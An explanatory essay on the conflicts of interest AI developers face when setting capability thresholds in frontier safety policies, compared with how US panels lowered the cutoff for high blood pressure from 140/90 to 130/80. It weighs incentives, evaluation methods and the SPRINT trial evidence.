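# Conflicts of interest in setting capability thresholds for frontier AI safety policies

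## What are capability thresholds and conflicts of interest?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer of an AI model must add protections, known as safeguards. The ability is usually a dangerous one, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers set these thresholds in frontier safety policies, in which they explain how they will test their most capable ("frontier") models for severe risks and respond to the results. Safeguards range from filters that block misuse to security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

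The companies that write the thresholds usually also pay for the safeguards, which gives them a conflict of interest. Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Guideline panels are groups of experts who define a condition or recommend how to diagnose and treat it. They decide what blood pressure or blood sugar counts as too high, and their members have often had financial ties to companies that sell the treatments.

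### How a threshold works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a typical threshold for known chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model reaches the threshold when it gains "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, such weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. Deciding how much help counts as significant requires judgement.

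Anthropic also plans safeguards for the threshold. Programs called classifiers screen for dangerous exchanges, with exemptions for trusted users who have a legitimate need. The company also pays outsiders to look for ways around the screening, and it maintains security controls on the model.

A company runs capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. For biological weapons, testers may ask the model questions written with biologists and compare its answers with those of experts. Alternatively, they may run an uplift trial, which measures how much access to the model helps novices with a task. Some companies also bring in an outside evaluator, a separate organisation that assesses the company's models or practices. An outside evaluator is "embedded" if it works inside the company with access like an employee's.

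A capability threshold differs from a training compute threshold, which is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, poses "systemic risk". Compute is easy to measure, and outsiders can verify it, but experts who answered an Oxford *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about its proper role. Some objected that developers can game compute thresholds and that these thresholds can quickly go out of date. The experts widely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system is too risky. A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the European law, urges the European Commission to explore thresholds that take capabilities into account.

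A risk threshold is more direct because it limits expected harm itself, stated as a probability and a size. For example, it might allow no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Aviation regulators use limits of this kind. They can because they have long records of flights and failures, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, whereas AI has no such history and may fail in ways nobody has seen before. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls capability thresholds "an effective compromise". Capabilities track danger better than compute does, and testers can measure them more easily than risk.

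That verdict favours what the Forum's members were already doing, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because testers can observe a model attempting a task but can't directly observe the probability of harm. However, a company that sets a capability threshold implicitly accepts whatever risk lies below it, and need not state how large that risk is. The Forum concedes that a capability threshold used alone may not account for how people will use a system after its release.

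### Where the policies came from

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed frontier safety policies in 2023. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to 19 September of that year. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind (2024) followed with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, and calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

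Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Each also promised to explain how it had decided on its thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The signatories could define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them.

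The commitments were voluntary and let the companies set their own thresholds. Signatories were to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counted twelve published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds.

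### Three decisions in every threshold

Setting a working capability threshold takes three decisions: where the line lies, whether a given case has crossed it, and what must follow. The UK government's good-practice guide *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) treats these as separate steps. Under the guide, a company should specify its thresholds in advance and tie them to "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It should also commit beforehand to the safeguards that each threshold calls for.

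The guide expressed doubt that the testing step was fully achievable, because the science of evaluation was too young for a fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably. It suggested setting thresholds low as a buffer. Nearly three years later, Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that it still could not say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. When a company fixes the wording of a threshold but not the test for it, much of the decision about whether a model has passed is left until someone reviews the results.

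In 2026, OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole sequence for the Critical cybersecurity threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing it at every stage. OpenAI at first announced only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it announced that it believed Astra met the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower level, High, cannot be released until the company has sufficiently minimised the risk, while a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

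OpenAI made each of these decisions itself. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was also revising the rules under which it made them. This doesn't show that OpenAI decided wrongly, and in Astra's case it decided against its own convenience. But a company that wanted to avoid the burden of safeguards could word a threshold so that it is harder to reach, interpret ambiguous results as falling below it, or weaken the response that crossing it requires. It could also weaken that response in advance with a competitor clause, which lets a company reduce its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model without them.

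The judgement that a model has crossed a threshold also does not always rest on a test of that model. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

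A disease cutoff, the measurement above which doctors say that a person has a condition, can be divided into the same parts. For high blood pressure, the line is a number. In the United States it had long been 140 over 90 millimetres of mercury, until a guideline panel lowered it to 130 over 80 in 2017. Whether a patient is over the line depends on how blood pressure is measured. It varies through the day and often rises in a doctor's presence, so a single reading in a clinic can put someone above a cutoff when an average of readings at home would not. The treatment that follows may be advice about salt and exercise or a daily drug. The 2017 panel did not recommend drugs for everyone it newly counted as having high blood pressure, so the number and the treatment can change separately.

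Any threshold will be wrong in some cases. If a diagnostic cutoff is too low, people are diagnosed with a condition that would never have harmed them (overdiagnosis), and if it is too high, people who would have benefited from treatment don't get it. Similarly, a capability threshold that is too low leads developers to put safeguards on harmless models, which gets in the way of, for instance, biologists with ordinary questions. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model is released without the safeguards it needs. Measurement can inform the choice between these errors, but someone still has to decide how many errors of one kind to accept in order to avoid one of the other.

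The comparison with medicine is imperfect in two ways. First, blood pressure is a quantity, and researchers have tracked outcomes in large numbers of patients at each level, whereas a capability threshold is a written description of a harm that hopefully has not yet occurred. Second, medicine divides the work. A panel sets the threshold, a clinician measures the patient's blood pressure, and the clinician and patient decide on treatment together. An AI company can do all three tasks itself.

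### What a conflict of interest is

A standard definition comes from *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), a report by the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. It defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or action on a primary one. The report's chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* explains the parts of the definition.

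The primary interest is the purpose of a professional activity. In medicine, that includes the welfare of patients and the integrity of research. For a capability threshold, it is protecting the public from severe harm, an aim AI companies adopted when they signed the Seoul commitments. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to family, friends or students. Most are legitimate and even desirable within limits. They become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

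Most conflict-of-interest rules cover pay, shares, research funding, gifts, jobs and other financial ties between a decision-maker and a company with a stake in the outcome. The committee thought money was easier to regulate fairly than other motives because it can be counted, though it did not consider money more corrupting. It also observed that companies exert influence mainly through money, since they cannot award prestigious scientific prizes. The committee cites social science research suggesting that even small gifts may sway decisions, and that people may not be conscious of the influence.

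An intellectual conflict is a stake in a conclusion that comes from one's own research, reputation or published views. A cardiologist who has argued for twenty years that doctors treat blood pressure too late has one when the cutoff for treatment comes up for revision. So does an AI researcher who has publicly predicted that models will soon be able to build weapons, or publicly ridiculed the idea. Intellectual conflicts are harder to manage than financial ones. A panel member with shares in a drug company can sell them or accept recusal (withdrawing from the discussion or the vote). People can't give up their opinions in the same way, and a panel that excluded everyone with a published view would exclude most of the people who know the subject. That is a reason to handle the two kinds of conflict separately, and to be wary of the argument that financial ties can be left alone because everyone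 has opinions.

A conflict of interest arises from a person's circumstances and exists whether or not the secondary interest has any effect, so having one is not misconduct. The committee calls finding a conflict "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". If a payment does distort a decision, that is a different problem, such as scientific misconduct or a kickback, and calls for other procedures.

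People who learn that they have a conflict often reply that they would never let money sway them. The committee answers that outsiders usually cannot establish motives, and that seriously trying to do so would be intrusive and slow. A better reply is that others should judge the decision on its merits and ignore the interests of whoever made it. The committee responds that most people affected by a professional decision cannot assess it, and that those who can may be able to do so only "after the damage has occurred". Many decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons on each side. These points apply with some force to capability thresholds, because much of the evidence is inside the companies and the event that would prove a threshold too high is the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

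Conflicts also differ in severity. The committee would ask how likely undue influence is, given the value of the secondary interest, the length and depth of the relationship, and the decision-maker's discretion. It would then ask how serious the harm could be, given what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and to whom the decision-maker is accountable. A guideline panel's decisions have wide reach, since a practice guideline may affect millions of people. AI companies have a lot of discretion because words such as "significantly" leave so much room for interpretation. Independent review lowers the severity, but only if the reviewers have no conflicts of their own. Sometimes an institution should tolerate a conflict because it needs the person. The committee gives the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery and whose help may be necessary to make an early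 trial safe. AI companies can make a similar case for their own staff, who know the models best.

Some pressures on an AI company's judgement may not be conflicts of interest. The committee distinguishes these from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties conflict and neither is clearly secondary, as when a doctor must choose between a patient's confidentiality and the safety of someone the patient might infect. Anthropic presents its dilemma in similar terms. It argues in its policy that if it paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. That may be true, but keeping pace also brings in revenue. Because the duty and the financial interest would both lead to the same decision, an outsider cannot tell from the decision which of them determined it.

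## Who gains when a threshold is moved?

Whether safeguards are worth having depends on what they cost and how much harm they prevent. Suppose a model has a probability p of causing a disaster that would do damage worth L. Safeguards cost C and remove a share r of that risk. Without them, the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the damage) is pL. With them, it falls by rpL. Society as a whole gains from the safeguards when rpL is larger than C, or:

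p > C/(rL)

A developer that looks only at its own accounts does the same sum with a smaller loss. If it pays the full cost of the safeguards but would bear only a share s of the damage, they save it srpL, and it wants them only when:

p > C/(srL)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the safeguards cost $10 million (C) and halve the risk (r = 0.5) of a disaster that would do $10 billion in damage (L). Society wants them once the probability of disaster passes 0.2%. A developer that would bear a tenth of the damage (s = 0.1) wants them only above 2%. Between 0.2% and 2%, the developer saves money by leaving out safeguards that society would want. At 1%, the safeguards prevent $50 million of expected damage, but the developer would bear only $5 million of that, which is less than the $10 million they cost.

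Nobody can measure p directly, so a company sets a capability threshold instead, and the more risk it is willing to accept, the higher it sets the threshold. The rule treats a rare catastrophe as no worse than many small accidents with the same total damage, so people who particularly want to avoid catastrophes would put society's line below 0.2%.

### The treatment threshold in medicine

The idea comes from medicine, where the physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease should treat once the probability is high enough for the expected benefit to outweigh the expected harm. The equations in *The threshold model revisited* put that probability at H/(H + B), where H is the harm of treating someone who is well and B is the net benefit of treating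 someone who is ill. The rule for safeguards has the same form. If no disaster was coming, the developer has wasted C, so H = C. If one was coming, the safeguards save rL at a cost of C, so B = rL − C. Substituting these gives a threshold of C/(rL).

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added a second threshold, for testing. A doctor should order a test only when the probability of disease lies in a middle range, where the result could change the decision. By the same reasoning, a developer whose own threshold for safeguards is a 2% risk has no financial reason to pay for an evaluation that could only show whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%, even though society would want safeguards at 1% and not at 0.1%.

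### Why a developer bears only part of the loss

A major AI disaster could hurt many people who are neither customers nor owners of the company responsible. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell and colleagues (2019) expected AI companies to under-invest in preventing such harm. They added that holding any one company liable for diffuse harms can be difficult, and that the largest losses may exceed what a company or its insurer can pay.

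Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined which AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, about the most that commercial insurers would cover. Based on their mid-2025 finances, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money if investors stayed calm, but many start-ups plausibly could not pay. Anthropic is probably in a stronger position now, after a major stock-market flotation (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the subject, though the conclusion that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem went against Trout's earlier argument.

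Even a company that can pay may not have to, because victims might be unable to prove that a particular model helped an attacker, or the law might limit what they can claim. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), also by Trout, proposed making developers liable for catastrophes regardless of fault, but only up to a cap, partly so that insurers could cover them. In the example above, a $1 billion cap would by itself reduce s to 0.1. The true value of s is unknown and probably varies a lot between companies and kinds of harm.

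Competition raises the developer's line further. If safeguards delay a release, customers may go to a rival. The company counts those lost sales as a cost, but for society they are mostly a transfer from one firm to another. Adding $40 million of lost sales to the $10 million in the example moves the developer's line from 2% to 10%. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that when one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable threshold, the others come under pressure to match it.

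However, safeguards also burden users, as when a filter blocks a biologist's ordinary question, and the developer doesn't bear all of that burden. If the burden on society is larger than the burden on the developer, the gap narrows. With s at 0.1, the two lines meet only when society's burden is ten times the developer's.

### Drug makers and AI developers want opposite things

A drug maker gains from a low disease threshold because more people then qualify for its drug. An AI developer gains from a high capability threshold because it has to pay for safeguards once a model crosses it. If these interests distort the thresholds, the likely result is overdiagnosis in medicine and missing safeguards in AI. Evidence from medicine can help show whether financial interests affect where thresholds are set, but in AI the expected bias is toward higher thresholds rather than lower ones.

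AI developers also differ from drug makers in that they benefit from vague thresholds, because they can decide what the words mean after they have seen the test results and know what safeguards would cost. Drug makers benefit from a clear number because doctors and insurers can act on it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observes that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. Setting a limit on risk in advance makes that harder, but it gives companies a reason to produce low estimates instead, such as putting the risk at 0.1% when the limit is 0.2%.

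Even honest estimates are uncertain enough to allow this. Anterola and colleagues tried to express companies' cyber thresholds as expected damage, multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm each would do. Most of their inputs were their own illustrative guesses. The estimate they used for yearly cybercrime damage, before any contribution from AI, had a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That tenfold range is as wide as the gap between society's threshold and the developer's in the example. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

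Existing policies are vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This vagueness fits the incentive but doesn't prove that the incentive caused it. Stelling and colleagues allow that leaving companies such discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain.

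Several other parties also have a stake in where the line goes:

| Party | Gains from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug maker | A lower disease cutoff | More people qualify for its drug |
| Insurer or health service that pays for treatment | A higher disease cutoff | It pays for fewer treatments |
| AI developer | A higher or vaguer capability threshold | Safeguards come later, cost less or depend on its own judgement |
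| AI developer with a powerful model to sell | Announcing that the model has crossed a threshold | Customers and investors learn how capable it is |
| Large AI developer, if the law binds everyone | A lower capability threshold | Fixed costs weigh more on smaller rivals |
| AI company staff with shares | Usually a higher capability threshold | Delays and costs reduce the value of their shares |
| Outside evaluators, safety researchers, and sellers of safeguards or insurance | A lower capability threshold | Demand for their work grows with perceived danger |
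| Users with legitimate needs | A higher capability threshold | They meet fewer restrictions |
| People a disaster would harm | A lower capability threshold | They bear the damage and pay little of the cost |

### How much a small move is worth

A small change to a disease cutoff can affect a lot of people. Suppose systolic blood pressure (the upper number) follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 18. About 20% of people would then be above 140 and 39% above 130. Lowering the cutoff from 140 to 130 would nearly double the number of people counted as having the condition, because the cutoff moves closer to the middle of the curve, where most people are. In a country with 100 million adults, that would add about 19 million potential customers. These are not estimates of how many people were affected in 2017, when the cutoff for the lower number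 changed as well.

Raising a capability threshold delays the point at which models reach it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, if a company sets a threshold at 40-hour tasks instead of 10-hour tasks, models reach it two doublings, or 7.2 months, later. Raising such a threshold by a factor of k adds a delay of 3.6 × log₂(k) months. If risk rose in proportion to task length, the tenfold gap between society's threshold and the developer's would mean a delay of about a year.

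This is also an illustration, since companies don't write their thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks in hours. METR's tasks cover programming and AI research, and progress elsewhere may be slower. In an earlier estimate, from January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 131 days for models released since 2023, which would lengthen the delay to 8.6 months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

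The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of threshold. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. This uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift a model's measured horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress at METR's current rate. A company that chose which people to time could therefore gain months without changing its policy.

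### Interests that push the other way

Some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating danger, and the companies do have reasons to, including advertising. A model that can find security flaws for a criminal can also find them for a paying customer, so a warning about the model also advertises it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported that technology optimists and people worried about catastrophe were both using METR's chart as evidence, and that chief executives had changed strategy because of what AI might eventually do. The same evidence can thus be used both to promote AI and to warn about it, but the report doesn't show that any company lowered a threshold to attract attention. A company gets publicity by announcing that a model has crossed a threshold, but it still has to pay for any safeguards that follow, so the motive should be strongest where crossing requires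 few of them. Anthropic did tell investors directly, in its November filing, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, although companies are also expected to disclose risks in such filings.

A large developer might also welcome strict thresholds because they burden smaller rivals. A $10 million safeguard would be trivial for Alphabet, but by Trout's figures it would have taken a tenth of the start-up Cohere's annualised revenue in mid-2025 and about a third of Mistral's. Thresholds burden rivals only if the law applies them to everyone, since a voluntary policy binds only the company that adopts it. Even a legal threshold would have little effect on smaller companies whose models are too weak to reach it. The nearest evidence is theoretical. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled developers of general-purpose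 AI and the specialist firms that adapt it, and found that well-placed safety standards can benefit all the firms they bind. The firms gain because the rules commit each of them to safety, rather than because competitors are driven out.

Fear of liability raises s, which brings the developer's line closer to society's. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI companies face unpredictable legal exposure and that documenting their safety work could reduce it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over misuse if they join a system of private oversight, which would attract only companies that worry about such lawsuits. However, the same fear can make companies less willing to make precise commitments, which are easier to violate than vague ones. Under a California law that Stelling and colleagues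 describe, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy.

Evaluators and safety researchers also benefit when AI looks dangerous, because funders, journalists and governments give them more attention. METR owes a good deal of its standing to its chart, which researchers, engineers and businesspeople have shared endlessly, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Yet METR's staff have tried to calm some of the excitement. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph". METR's November update also included results that make AI look weaker. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. This is modest evidence, but an organisation trying to raise alarm would have had reason to leave that result out.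 Evaluators that depend on AI companies for access to models also have a reason not to alarm those companies too much.

Staff shareholdings mostly add to the pressure for higher thresholds. An employee who helps decide whether a model has crossed a threshold may also own shares in the company. An employee with a hypothetical $2 million in shares would lose $20,000 if a delay lowered the share price by 1%. A disaster would also lower the price, but the employee can lose no more than the shares are worth, however large the damage. Impressive announcements can raise the share price, so the same employee might gain from declaring a model powerful and lose from the safeguards that follow.

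There is little direct evidence of how financial interests affect decisions about thresholds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of shareholder pressure to cut corners, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points to rising pay packages, but neither measures the effect on thresholds. Recusal would be hard to apply if everyone who knows a model well enough to judge it holds shares in the company.

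## What happened when the cutoff for high blood pressure was lowered?

The old American cutoff for high blood pressure, or hypertension, was 140/90. The first number is the systolic pressure, when the heart beats, and the second is the diastolic pressure, between beats. Three American panels revisited the subject between 2003 and 2017. The share of members with financial ties to drug companies differed greatly between panels, so their decisions give some idea of whether such ties affect where a cutoff is set.

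### A new label in 2003

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, had sponsored blood pressure guidelines by its Joint National Committee since 1977. The *Seventh Report of the Joint National Committee* (Chobanian, Bakris and colleagues, 2003), known as JNC 7, left the cutoff for high blood pressure at 140/90 but introduced the category "prehypertension" for systolic pressure from 120 to 139 or diastolic pressure from 80 to 89. About 45 million American adults fell into the new category.

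The committee relied on studies of more than a million people, in which deaths from heart disease and stroke rose steadily from 115/75 upwards, doubling with every 20 points of systolic or 10 points of diastolic pressure. A steady rise has no natural cutoff. People with a systolic pressure of 135 are in more danger than people at 120, but a panel also needs trials to find out whether treating people at 135 does more good than harm.

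JNC 7 advised against treating the new group with drugs on the basis of blood pressure alone. The committee wrote that prehypertension "is not a disease category" and that people in it should get firm advice about their lifestyle.

*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) used published disclosures to count the panel's ties to industry. Nine of the 11 members had ties, to a median of 12 companies each. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis, which all sold blood pressure drugs, each had ties to eight of the 11. Moynihan and colleagues found no mention of possible harms from the new label in the panel's report. They warn that their data cannot show that ties cause panels to widen definitions.

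Some of the panel's advice went against those companies' interests. The panel recommended thiazide diuretics, which are old and cheap, as the first drug for most patients, while the three companies were selling newer kinds of drugs. But it also expected patients to need two or more drugs to reach their target blood pressure, which would help manufacturers generally.

### A looser target in 2014, and a dissent

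The NHLBI stopped sponsoring such guidelines in 2013, while its eighth panel was still working, and the panel published without an official sponsor. The *2014 Evidence-Based Guideline for the Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults* (James, Oparil and colleagues, 2014) used only randomised trials as evidence, whereas JNC 7 had drawn on a broader and less systematic review. It covered the blood pressure at which drugs improve people's health and how far drugs should lower it, but did not address the definition of hypertension.

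For people aged 60 or over, the panel found strong evidence for bringing blood pressure below 150/90. The evidence on going below 140 was weaker and suggested no further benefit, though it did not rule one out. The panel therefore advised doctors to start drugs at a systolic pressure of 150 and aim for below 150, instead of the 140 that JNC 7 had used for both. It kept 140 for younger adults, but based that only on expert opinion.

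Four of the 17 panel members declared industry ties or other potential conflicts. They could join the discussion but recused themselves from the relevant votes. A recommendation normally needed a two-thirds majority, or three-quarters if it rested on expert opinion.

Four members publicly disagreed with the looser target, though they had sat through the same evidence review as those who supported it. With Fine, a scientist at the NHLBI, they argued for keeping the target at 140, 10 points lower, for people over 60 who had neither diabetes nor chronic kidney disease. They published their dissent as *Evidence Supporting a Systolic Blood Pressure Goal of Less Than 150 mmHg: The Minority View* (Wright, Fine and colleagues, 2014).

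### The SPRINT trial

A large trial of lower targets, the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT), was already under way. It enrolled 9,361 Americans aged 50 or over with a systolic pressure between 130 and 180 and a raised risk of heart disease. It excluded people with diabetes or a previous stroke. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to a target below 120 and half to a target below 140 (Wright, Williamson and colleagues, 2015, *A Randomized Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control*). Patients and doctors knew the assignments, but the committee that classified heart attacks and other outcomes did not.

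Doctors adjusted each patient's drugs to meet their group's target. In the standard group, they aimed for a systolic pressure of 135 to 139 and cut the dose if the pressure fell too low, for example below 130 at a single visit. After a year, the average systolic pressure was 121 in the intensive group and 136 in the standard group. Over the whole trial, patients took an average of 2.8 blood pressure drugs in the intensive group and 1.8 in the standard group.

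The main outcome combined heart attacks and other acute coronary problems, strokes, heart failure and death from cardiovascular causes. The trial was meant to follow people for about five years on average, but the NHLBI ended the treatment comparison after a median of 3.26 years because the intensive group was doing better.

| Share of patients with each outcome | Target below 120 | Target below 140 |
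|---|---|---|
| Main combined outcome | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Death from any cause | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| Heart failure | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Heart attack | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Stroke | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Serious adverse event possibly or definitely due to treatment | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Acute kidney injury or failure (serious cases) | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Fainting (serious cases) | 2.3% | 1.7% |

The differences in heart attacks and strokes, taken separately, were small enough to be due to chance. Intensive treatment reduced the risk of the main outcome by 25% in relative terms and 1.6 percentage points in absolute terms, so doctors had to treat 61 people intensively for a little over three years to prevent one main-outcome event. Per thousand people, intensive treatment meant about 16 fewer of these events and 12 fewer deaths, but about 22 more serious adverse events that the trial's safety officer linked to treatment.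 Most people would accept that exchange, since it prevented deaths and many of the adverse events were treatable. The balance would look worse for people at lower risk, who have fewer heart attacks and strokes to prevent but may still get the side effects.

Money from drug companies probably does not explain the result. The US National Institutes of Health paid for SPRINT. Two companies donated some of the drugs but had no other role.

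### From 140/90 to 130/80

The American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) took over the national guideline from the NHLBI. In November 2017, they and nine other professional bodies lowered the cutoff to 130/80 in the *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation, and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults* (Whelton, Carey and colleagues, 2017). The upper half of what JNC 7 had called prehypertension, and had insisted was not a disease, became "stage 1 hypertension".

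Muntner, Carey and colleagues (2017), in *Potential U.S. Population Impact*, estimated the effect from a national health survey of 9,623 adults:

| Share of US adults | Under JNC 7 | Under the 2017 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Have hypertension | 31.9% | 45.6% |
| Advised to take blood pressure drugs | 34.3% | 36.2% |
| Above their treatment target, among those already on drugs | 39.0% | 53.4% |

The 2017 figures amount to 103.3 million people with hypertension, of whom 81.9 million were advised to take drugs. The new cutoff therefore added about 31 million people to the first group, but the number advised to take drugs rose by only about 4 million. (The share advised to take drugs under JNC 7 is larger than the share with hypertension, presumably because JNC 7 set a lower target for people with diabetes or kidney disease.)

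The guideline made drug treatment for stage 1 hypertension depend on a person's overall risk. According to *Projected Impact of Nonpharmacologic Management of Stage 1 Hypertension Among Lower-Risk US Adults*, people with stage 1 hypertension qualified for drugs if they were 65 or older, had cardiovascular disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease, or had at least a 10% chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years. The others, about 21 million people according to Muntner and colleagues, were to get advice about diet, exercise, weight and alcohol.

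Drug makers, however, may have gained more from people already on treatment. More than half of them were above the new, lower target, so their doctors would have a reason to add a drug, as SPRINT's doctors typically did. A count of new patients leaves this out. All seven people who made the estimate also sat on the panel that wrote the guideline. They emphasized the "small increase" in people advised to take drugs, which is the most reassuring way to describe the change, though their place on the panel is no reason to doubt the survey figures.

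### What a reading of 130 means

SPRINT's staff used an automated machine that took three readings after the patient had sat quietly for five minutes. LeFevre, a member of the 2014 panel, wrote in the commentary *ACC/AHA Hypertension Guideline* (2018) that a proper measurement takes about ten minutes and that clinics do not routinely take one. Automated readings with no clinician in the room are 5 to 10 points lower than readings with one present. LeFevre concluded that doctors should not apply the new targets to ordinary clinic readings.

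Careless measurement can greatly increase the number of people diagnosed. In the invented bell curve used earlier, 39% of people are above 130. If clinic readings come out 7 points too high, everyone whose careful reading would be above 123 gets a diagnosis, which is 54% of people. The error adds 15 percentage points, nearly as many as the 19 added by lowering the cutoff from 140 to 130. The 2017 panel told doctors how to measure properly but could not make them do it.

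Likewise, the same model can be over a capability threshold at one AI company and under it at another if the first company gives it better tools and more attempts.

### The family physicians' objection

The American Academy of Family Physicians, whose members treat much of the country's high blood pressure, declined to endorse the 2017 guideline. It objected that the panel had made over 100 recommendations but commissioned a systematic review for only four questions. It also objected that the review had not assessed the harms of treating to a lower pressure, and it saw no evidence that patients do better when doctors use the recommended risk calculator to decide who gets blood pressure drugs.

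The AAFP thought the panel had given SPRINT too much weight and other trials too little. SPRINT ended early because its results looked good, and stopping a trial for that reason can exaggerate the benefit and leaves less time to see harms. At two successive checks, SPRINT's results had passed a boundary set in advance, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't rule out exaggeration. LeFevre reported that the panel's pooled analysis of nine trials found no statistically significant reduction in deaths, heart failure or kidney events. Major cardiovascular events fell from 7.3% to 6.2%, so doctors would have to treat 91 people to prevent one such event.

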